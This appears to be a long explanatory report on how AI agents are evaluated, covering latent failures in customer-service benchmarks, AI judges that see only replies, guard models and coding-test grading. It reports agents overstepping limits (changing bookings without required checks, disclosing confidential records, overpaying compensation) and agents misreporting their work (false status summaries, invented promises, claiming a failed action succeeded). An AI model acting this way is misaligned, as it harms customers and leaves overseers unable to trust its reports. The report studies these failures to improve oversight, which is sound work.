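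Researchers often run each task four times and report the share of tasks the agent gets right every time. An agent that gets each task right in exactly three of its four runs has a 75% success rate but scores zero on this measure.

### A cancellation without a date check

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel an airline reservation, which the airline allows within 24 hours of booking. The customer gives the reservation number and says they booked it that morning. A careful agent looks up the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time before cancelling, while a hasty agent takes the customer's word and cancels at once.

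If the customer told the truth, both agents leave the database in the same state and get the same score, although the hasty agent's run is a latent failure. If the customer actually booked last week, the hasty agent cancels a reservation it should have left alone and fails the task. The database check can therefore expose the habit of skipping lookups, but only in tasks where the customer says something false that changes what the agent should do.

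The same is true after the company deploys the agent. Suppose the agent skips the date check in 15% of cancellations, and 2% of customers give the wrong date, whether or not the agent checks. About three cancellations in 1,000 will then break the policy. If customers find out that the agent sometimes accepts their dates without checking, and 20% start giving the wrong date, the number rises to 30 in 1,000 although the agent hasn't changed.

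Agents sometimes give in to customers like these. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 with simulated customers who made false claims about what they were entitled to. The customers got a forbidden change in 20% of runs, across 20 airline tasks run four times each. The customers were also persuasive, so a missing lookup may not explain every case.

### Successes that hide a violation

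The cancelled reservation is only one way to reach the right database by the wrong route. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, proposed a broader assessment, called procedure-aware evaluation, with four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own standard.
- Efficiency covers time, words, tool calls and redundant steps.
- Interaction quality includes whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.
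- Procedural integrity is whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, and did what it said it had done.

A success counts only if the run also passes six yes-or-no checks, four on procedural integrity and two on wishes and questions. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these checks a "corrupt success". They tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. GPT-5 judged each run from the full transcript, the policy and the expected result.

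| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: success rate before and after the gate | 79% → 58% | 61% → 27% | 68% → 16% |
| Retail: four-out-of-four reliability | 58% → 24% | 31% → 4% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline: success rate before and after the gate | 60% → 44% | 48% → 30% | 40% → 9% |
| Airline: four-out-of-four reliability | 44% → 18% | 28% → 6% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral on airline tasks) of the runs graded as successes failed at least one check. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark's retail tasks, but lower once successes that failed a check no longer counted. A company using the benchmark to choose between the two could therefore have picked the one that broke more rules.

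Some of the fall comes from combining six checks. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all six in about 74% (0.95⁶) of its successful runs. Four-out-of-four reliability requires 24 passed checks in addition to four correct databases. A company that considers every check essential should want a gate this strict, but the gate gives a misstated baggage rule the same weight as an unauthorised refund, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

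Many of the violations were in what the agent told people. In one task, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed the customer as "regular", but transferred the customer to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". The run got full marks because the database had not changed. In another task, Kimi rebooked a customer on the correct flight but said that the second leg left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m.

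A grader could have found these residual errors by comparing the agent's messages with the database, but that would not have revealed the missing date check.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it got the best results. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them for each agent. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but not evidence of how many the judge missed, and a judge might well miss more in its own model's work. GPT-5's 27% is therefore less certain than the other figures, though its lead over Mistral is so large that such a bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

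The same reading also revealed faults in the benchmark. One customer wanted to cancel a non-refundable ticket because of a family emergency. The agent correctly refused to cancel it, change the date or add insurance, and then offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book it. The run passed because the database was unchanged. It would have failed if the agent had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it. The judge faulted the agent for the missing booking, although the simulator had caused it. The judge also criticized the agent, with more justification, for trying to transfer the customer to a human after the customer had ruled that out.

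### Searching the trajectory for a missing lookup

To measure latent failures, Rabinovich and colleagues looked only for missing lookups. They started from ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a written policy into code and uses it to block forbidden actions. They instead applied the code to finished runs:

1. A language model reads the policy and writes a guard for each tool that changes the database. The guard for cancellations looks up the reservation, subtracts the booking time from the current time, and checks that the difference is under 24 hours.
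2. After a run, a program goes through the trajectory and stops at every call that changed the database.
3. It runs the guard for that call. Whenever the guard needs a lookup, the program searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same lookup or another that gives the same information. A search that lists available flights, for example, also establishes that a particular flight is available.
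4. If the program finds no such lookup, and the final database is correct, the run counts as a latent failure.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Latent failures made up 4 to 8.5% of all runs, and 8 to 17% of runs in which the agent changed the database, the only runs where a latent failure is possible. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 latent failures in 98 such runs. Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight had the status "available" before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added a tool for this check because the benchmark lacked one, so part of the rate depends on their change.

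A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it skipped these checks. Gemini 3 Pro failed the fewest runs of the six models, at 23%, but had a latent failure rate of 14%, compared with 9% for GPT-oss-120b, which failed 40% of its runs.

Even the 8 to 17% may be too low as a share of successful runs, because the denominator includes failed runs. Qwen2.5-72B changed the database in 144 runs, but only about 78 of its 200 runs succeeded. Its 12 latent failures are about 8% of the 144 runs, but at least 15% of the successful runs that changed the database.

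### Why the rates differ so much

In the PolicyGuide paper (August 2026), Kang and colleagues counted individual changes to the database instead of runs. In successful airline runs, 25.4% of the changes GPT-5.4 made lacked a required lookup. The rate was 47.6% for retail and zero for telecom. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 83%. They used AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check each run against them.

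| Source | What counts as a violation | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Missing lookup | Runs with a database change | 8–17% |
| Kang and colleagues | Missing lookup | Database changes in successful runs | 25% airline, 48% retail, 0% telecom |
| Kang and colleagues, telecom audit | Any required step missing or out of order | Successful runs | 65% |
| Cao and colleagues | Failure of any of six checks | Successful runs | 27–78% |
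| Sharma and colleagues | Breach of any extracted rule | Successful runs | 83% |

The rates differ partly because some are measured per change and others per run. If an agent makes two changes in each of ten runs and skips one lookup in five of those runs, it skips the lookup for 25% of changes but in 50% of runs. If it makes one change with a lookup in each of nine runs and ten changes without lookups in the tenth, the rates are 53% of changes and 10% of runs. Converting a rate per change into a rate per run requires knowing how the skipped lookups are distributed across runs.

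The definition of a violation matters even more, as the two telecom rates for GPT-5.4 show. Counting missing lookups gave a rate of zero because it couldn't detect most of the steps the telecom policy requires. Agents have to diagnose a problem before trying to fix it, ask for consent, and confirm that the fix worked, often by guiding the customer through steps on the phone. Two of the paper's authors separately listed the required steps and their order, then agreed on a final list. Of 160 runs, 79 succeeded, but only 28 of these followed every step that applied. The successful runs followed 86% of the individual steps, so most of them probably went wrong in only a few places.

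The measured rate can also depend on the checker, even when the runs and definition are the same. Rabinovich and colleagues had one researcher label about 400 runs by hand and found a latent failure rate of 7% for both agents in the sample. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex missed lookups that the agents had made, and gave rates of 17% and 20%.

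In two papers by one group, the same guard model seemed to help by one count and do harm by the other. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026) added a model that reads the conversation before each database change and can block it. In that paper, 33.8% of airline changes lacked a required lookup with GPT-5.4 alone, and 29.1% did with the guard. In the group's August paper, the figures were 25.4% alone and 32.5% with the guard. The papers' success rates match, both with and without the guard, so they probably scored the same runs. However, the August count includes only successful runs, and the June count apparently includes failed ones too. A measure that can reverse like this is a risky basis for choosing a guard.

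### Are the violations trivial?

AgentPex reports a violation rate of 83%, but the violations it counts are largely trivial. It recorded 723 violations across all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs, successful or not. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the airline's instructions prohibit but which rarely matters.

Sharma and colleagues describe a run in which a customer suspected that some of her seven reservations were duplicates. The agent found the conflicting flights and cancelled the two she chose. The benchmark gave the run full marks, and AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. AgentPex deducted points for four messages that included a tool call, for four remarks that were too subjective or polite, such as that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. Only the missing lookup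 might matter to an airline, since a cancellation can fail without an error message. But the requirement to look again came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task, not from the policy.

People checked 13 of the flags by hand and found no false alarms. In each case, the agent had done what the tool reported. But a tool can be right every time and still make the problem look worse than it is, because it flags a chatty message the same way as a skipped identity check. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who get an alert for every minor deviation will soon stop paying attention.

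Trivial violations can also hide serious ones. On the rules about the order of steps, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 and Claude scored 59.2. o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, but it was the only one of the three models that changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A company that chose the model with the higher score would therefore have got worse security.

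The objection is weaker against the other studies. The latent failure rate ignores style and counts only lookups the agent skipped before changing the database. Cao and colleagues' cases are more mixed, including wrong prices and invented policies but also unnecessary transfers to a human and a correct rule stated without its exception. The 8 to 17% is probably the most useful of these figures for someone worried about unauthorised changes, while a company worried about misinformed customers would learn more from the 27 to 78%.

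These rates should not be applied to the newest models, because the agents in the table were built on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.4, all older than GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on the physics problems. Newer models may skip fewer checks, but a higher success rate on τ-bench would not be enough evidence of that, because success rates and skipped checks were only loosely related among the six models that Rabinovich and colleagues tested.

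### Equal scores with a guard, unequal scores without one

The guard in the PolicyGuard paper does the same job as the reviewers of the two report-writing teams. It reads the whole conversation, goes through a checklist, and either allows a database change or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues added this guard to three airline agents, using the same model for the guard as for the agent. Of the 24 tasks that call for a refusal, they counted how many each agent got right in all four runs.

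| Agent | Tasks right with the guard | Changes the guard blocked in those tasks | Tasks right without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24 of 24 | 14 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 24 | 3 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 of 24 | 18 | 18 of 24 |

With the guard, all three agents get a perfect final grade, so the grade doesn't show which of them depend on the guard. The number of blocked changes is a good indication. Claude needed the guard least and lost one task without it, while the other two lost six each. The count doesn't measure intercepted errors exactly, because some blocked changes may have been harmless.

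Even a complete trajectory would not have contained this information, because the software removes the agent's attempt when the guard blocks a change. The researchers had to count the guard's decisions separately. ToolGuard, by contrast, leaves a visible message that the agent violated a policy. Unless a company keeps the guard's own log, it will lose the record of the errors the guard catches.

A guard can also improve the final grade without improving how well the agent follows the procedure. In the telecom audit, adding the PolicyGuard model raised the number of successful runs from 79 to 88 out of 160, but the number that also followed every required step fell from 28 to 21. Although the fall could be due to chance, there was no sign of an improvement to match the higher success rate, probably because PolicyGuard checks only database changes and much of the telecom procedure happens before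 them. The later PolicyGuide system follows the conversation from the start and gives the agent the next step. With it, 142 runs succeeded and 90 of these followed every step, but conversations took more than five times as long.

### Following an error from one agent to the next

Companies can also divide a job among several agents, and one agent may catch another's error or pass it along. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied this by building five simulated office workflows and running each with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They recorded separately whether an error occurred, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the job was completed.

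In one workflow, a sales team wants to offer a customer an 18% discount. A finance manager said in a meeting that he was inclined to support it, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents summarise the meeting, update the customer's record, prepare a sales forecast and write the customer an email. In one run, the agents left out of the summary that the manager was giving only his personal view, recorded the request as reviewed, and wrote in the email that the discount was approved.

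Ma and colleagues checked every document, so they could locate where such errors started. The first summaries misstated whether the discount had been approved in 2% of cases, compared with 29% for the customer records written next. The error most often first appeared in that record's status field, probably because a short status label has little room for "one manager is in favour but the committee hasn't decided".

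The workflow caught wrong information before it reached the customer in 60 of the 96 cases (62.5%) where it appeared during a handoff. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Only about 100 runs produced a final email, so more than a third of the emails were wrong. Someone reading only the emails could not have known that the status field was the place to start.

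In a second workflow, the agents intercepted almost no errors. One agent passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with access to confidential records, then relayed the answer. The specialist disclosed something the employee was not allowed to see in 73 of 90 runs, and the first agent passed it on in 70 of them. The specialist could have asked what the employee was permitted to know, but it never did. The three disclosures that the first agent didn't pass on all involved the same model, so even this 4% catch rate is weak evidence about the other nine models.

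In a third workflow, several agents could each pay compensation to a customer, up to their own limit. Each payment could be within its agent's limit, but the total exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs. This error is still visible in the final record, where a grader would find it by adding up the payments, but not by checking each one against its agent's limit.

Knowing where an error gets through makes it easier to fix. Ma and colleagues changed the second workflow to pass along the employee's permissions with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, there were no unauthorised disclosures, and the employee got an answer every time. After a similar repair to the sales workflow, the targeted error still occurred in three of 20 runs.

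## AI judges that read only the final reply

A benchmark such as τ-bench can compare database records because someone worked out the correct record for each task in advance. Nobody has done that for a new request from a real customer, so companies often have another AI model read the request and the agent's reply and decide whether the agent handled the case well. This judge gives a final-quality grade, so it cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. It may still give poor grades to many runs that contain such a fault for unrelated reasons, and a careless tester will count those grades as detections.

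Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how large this mistake can be by planting faults in the work of a simulated agent.

### A support desk with planted faults

The simulated agent is a fixed script, not a language model, that handles refund requests for an online retailer. It always follows the retailer's procedure, which is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, check whether the customer is eligible, issue the refund or pass the case to a human, and reply. The refund tool doesn't require an eligibility check, so an agent could skip the check and still pay the right amount.

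The test includes 100 of the script's correct runs. Mohammadi's software made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run, called its clean parent, and then carrying out the edited version, so that the tools responded as they would to a real fault. It made 50 faulty runs of each of six types, 300 in all.

Four of the six types leave the reply unchanged. Suppose a customer is entitled to a full refund of €80. In the clean run, the agent checks eligibility, refunds €80 and tells the customer. In the faulty run, it skips the check, refunds €80 and sends the same message. A judge that sees only the request and the reply receives identical text in both cases, so it can't tell the runs apart. If its verdicts vary at random, it is equally likely to flag either run.

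In 125 of the 200 runs with an unchanged reply, the agent still reached the right outcome, so these failures were latent. In the other 75, it refunded too much but stated the correct amount in its reply. Comparing database records would catch those 75 but not the 125.

### Paired discrimination

Tests of AI judges often report recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of their clean parents that it also flags:

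paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean parents

A judge scores +100 points if it flags every faulty run and no clean parent, and zero if it flags both equally often, regardless of its recall.

Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024. One read only the request and the reply, and was told that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure. The other read every step and had to check each against the procedure.

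| Planted fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
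| Refunded the full price despite a restocking fee | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +100 |
| Stopped before refunding or passing the case on | Yes | 100% | +66 | 96% | +96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +16 | 18% | +18 |

The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean runs. In the first row, the reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs, for a recall of 34%. It also flagged 17 of their 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is 34% − 34% = 0.

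This judge objected more often to refunds in general. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean replies that announced a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that passed the case to a human. Recall is higher for the faults in the third and fourth rows because they can occur only where a refund is due. The table's twofold difference in recall between a missing eligibility check and a missing policy lookup is therefore not evidence that the judge was better at noticing the missing check.

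The reply-only judge's recall also depended on the software running the model. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October with a newer version of that software, recall on the four types fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

Sorting the faults by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was only +39 points for faults that led to a wrong outcome and +5 points for those that didn't, and all of it came from the two types of fault that change the reply. A company that saw only the judge's flag rates, 84% and 45% respectively, might wrongly conclude that it catches most of the faults that matter.

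Another judge, based on the even smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, read every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about −1. Because three-quarters of the runs were faulty, it was still right about 74% of all runs, compared with 63% for the reply-only judge. A company choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the judge that flagged almost everything. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from tests of grading checklists. One checklist caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% if nine in ten reports were flawed, and 52% if half were.

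Faults are probably much rarer in real use than in such tests. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty and the reply-only judge kept the same error rates, it would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 clean ones. Someone checking the flagged runs would have to read about 11 to find one fault.

### What the step judge caught and missed

The step judge flagged all 200 runs with an unchanged reply and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

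The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they could read, so Mohammadi tested these separately. A judge told to check the steps but given only the reply still couldn't separate the unchanged-reply faults from their parents. A judge given every step but told to judge only the reply had a paired discrimination of +69 points on these faults. It flagged every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. Judges therefore needed the record of steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check the steps helped with the less obvious ones.

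The step judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Each planted promise was one of four fixed sentences, such as a promise that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The judge caught all eight replies with the promise of a €10 voucher but only one of the 42 with any of the other three sentences. In one run, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appears in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and approved the run with 92% confidence.

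In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. Taking the majority verdict of three attempts tripled the time but didn't help, mostly because all three attempts missed the same promises. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply against the record, but a company that uses a step judge probably needs one.

The planted faults don't show how often either judge would be right about a real agent. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 runs. A program that checked the outcome and eight fixed rules found a fault in 13 of them. In all 13, the fault was that the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and the step judge flagged six. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47, compared with four for the step judge.

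On this evidence, neither judge is clearly better at finding the faults this agent made. In all seven faults the step judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. Its replies in the planted early stops never sounded like one. The comparison is weak because it includes only 13 faulty runs and relies on a program that could not detect invented promises or a missing policy lookup. But it suggests that the step judge's large advantage depends on agents skipping checks, as they did in the airline tests.

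The experiment is also limited to one setting and two small, old models. A current model would probably notice more of the invented promises. But if it read only the request and the reply, it would do no better on a fault that leaves the reply unchanged, because its input would be the same with or without the fault.

### Longer runs

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on longer and more varied work than the six-step support-desk script. They collected 1,000 runs by five AI agents on web research, tool use and customer service, and had people label each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A step that corrects an earlier mistake counts as correct, but steps that build on the mistake before the correction count as wrong. The two people who labelled each run agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

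Even in successful runs, people labelled 8% of the steps as wrong in the customer-service tasks (from τ²-bench) and 12% in the harder of the two sets of web research tasks. However, the share of correct steps is not a good grade for an agent. The weakest agent got a fairly high share because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make further mistakes.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the same steps. The best judge, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps. It did worse at the more useful task of finding the first error in a run, or recognizing that there was none, which it did correctly for 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, the judges' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for individual steps and by 11 to 22 for the first error.

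The judges too often labeled steps as correct. They overlooked small factual errors in long messages and often failed to notice when an agent repeated a failed action without changing anything. They also marked correct steps as wrong when they read too much into a rule or assumed one that didn't exist.

An agent's false claims in the record can also mislead a judge that reads it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In tests of 12 judges on 1,302 web-browsing runs, at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed, according to experts. These judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models are probably harder to fool.

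### Does checking the process punish valid alternatives?

Critics of grading the process often object that an agent may solve a task well in a way the grader didn't expect. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing methods that compare each run with a single reference path, because many tasks have several valid solutions. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks.

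In Mohammadi's experiment, the eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and cost almost nothing to run, but they missed all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. A ninth rule required the same steps in the same order as the script. It caught all 50 without flagging any clean runs, which is unsurprising because the script had produced them. When Mohammadi applied this rule to the language model's 60 runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed the other checks.

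Only some of the 27 were harmless variations. Ten passed under a looser rule that allowed extra steps. In these, the agent had done something twice, such as passing the case to a human. In the other 17, the agent had passed the case on without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires this check before the agent moves any money, and passing a case on moves none. But the agent is supposed to pass a case on when the customer is not eligible, and it had not checked whether that was so. The strict rule was therefore wrong about between ten and 27 of the 47 runs, depending on how one reads the procedure.

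This is strong evidence against requiring a fixed order of steps, but much weaker evidence against a rule such as "no refund without an eligibility check". An agent can follow that rule and still find a better way to help the customer.

Outcome grades can also penalise unexpected solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy, although its solution was better for the customer. Lù and colleagues found that the official rules of web-browsing benchmarks, which mostly check the answer or final state, recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one case, the rules required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. A grader that examines the process has the same problem if it recognises only one form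 of success.

A program can check an agent's process without prescribing a route or using an AI judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes a written contract for each task that lists what the agent must check and which documents it may use. The program compares the contract with the record of the agent's searches. Suppose someone asks whether a company wrote a report after an incident. The agent may search the possible locations in any order, but it may not answer "no" until it has searched all of them. If it checks only one and correctly guesses that no report exists, the comparison reveals a latent failure.

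Flynt's main example doesn't show this advantage very well. An agent answered that a web page had not been created on a given date, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two AI judges, built on Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT 5.5, read only the question and the response and scored it 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. One praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. The example is good evidence that a fluent response can fool a judge that doesn't know the facts, but any grader with the correct answer would have caught the error without the record of searches. The paper's other two detailed examples also involve wrong answers.

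A contract also takes work to write. Flynt's software drafts one by observing an agent, and a person then corrects the draft. If the agent skipped a necessary check, the contract will omit it too unless the reviewer notices.

For tasks that don't reduce to such rules, a judge model may still need to assess each step, and its criteria can allow for exploration. Fan and colleagues label reasonable attempts that lead nowhere as neutral. *ClawTrack* (2026) goes further and varies the criteria by stage, so its judge, based on Claude Opus 4.8, doesn't mark down an early exploratory step for lacking the verification expected of later steps.

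### One rubric or a list of separate checks?

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that dividing a rubric into separate criteria improves AI grading, as judging each step may help with trajectories. They compared AI grades with expert grades on four kinds of work. In the simplest method, the AI grader received the whole rubric and gave a score in one call. In another, a model divided the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. In a third, the grader judged one required item per call, and software added up the results.

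With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the average errors, as a percentage of the scoring scale, were:

| Work | Whole rubric in one call | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4% | 13.6% (sub-criteria) |
| Chatbots' responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% (sub-criteria) |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% (one item per call) |
| An agent's attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% (one item per call) |

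Judging one item per call seemed to help weaker models with the biology questions, perhaps because smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. But several of the differences in both directions could be due to chance.

Dev and colleagues advise letting the grader apply a detailed rubric all at once, not making the rubric less detailed. The single call used the experts' rubrics unchanged, and those for the biology questions listed up to 22 items per question. The sub-criteria that did poorly were written and weighted by a model using artificial examples, so those results are weaker evidence about lists written by experts. Other evidence is mixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that listing sub-criteria slightly reduced agreement between AI judges on two datasets, but *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit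 for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a study of long web tasks in which graded checkpoints agreed with people better than one overall judgment did.

All the graders in the RAND report date from 2025 or earlier. Asgari and colleagues used the much newer Claude 5.5 models and found that the content of the checks usually mattered far more than their format. Their main test used AI-written reports on the security of simulated computer systems. With six checks written by a person, 96% of the correct reports passed when the checks were formatted as a list and 98% when they were formatted as a paragraph. With twelve checks written by Claude Opus, only 4% passed in either format. Both sets caught every flawed report, but many of the model's checks required things that the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

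Format did matter in one test, where the judge had to decide whether answers and summaries were faithful to their sources. The judge passed 41% of the faithful responses when given ten general checks as a list, but 75% when given the same checks as a paragraph. With the list, a response had to pass every check, but with the paragraph, the judge could overlook one doubtful point. Small failure rates on individual checks add up, as they did with the six-check gate for customer-service agents.

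Asking a model to review the checks didn't fix the problem. Claude Opus repeatedly revised a set of checks written by a person, without seeing any graded examples. It added new requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

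## Coding agents graded by whether the tests pass

A company that uses an AI agent to write software often doesn't need an AI judge, because it can run the program and check the results automatically. Programmers have long done this with tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

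OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. Each problem comes with two sets of tests that the agent can't see. Tests in one set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while those in the other already pass and should continue to. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test, so an agent gets no credit for a fix that breaks something else.

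There are two ways to learn more about an agent's work than whether the tests pass. A grader can examine the patch more closely to find faults that the tests don't check for. Someone can also read the record of how the agent wrote the patch, which can show whether the agent reached a good patch in a way that might not work next time.

### Patches that pass but aren't ready to use

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into the official code. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Research Update*, which compared automatic tests with a human judgment of whether a patch was ready to merge. METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

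The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge. The reviewers estimated a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch usable. For the four patches that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do a whole task.

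| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original fixes. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and a small company might accept a patch with poor documentation.

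All of these faults are residual errors, and a reviewer can find them by reading the patch. A later METR study, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, a similar but less extreme result.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024. It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

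One problem was to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignored some of the information in those programs. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions. An agent could fix the tool and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve from the description, an agent could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure improvement.

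The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning, but not its patch, showed that it recalled such a setting from later versions of the software.

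OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. A benchmark can therefore underrate an agent on some tasks and overrate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

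### Would a maintainer merge it?

The company Cognition designed FrontierCode to grade what METR's reviewers judged by hand. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what would make a patch mergeable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a grader that combines hidden tests with the maintainer's rubric, which covers correctness, style and the project's conventions.

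Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has stricter criteria and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Each patch gets a weighted score on the rubric, but one that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
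| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

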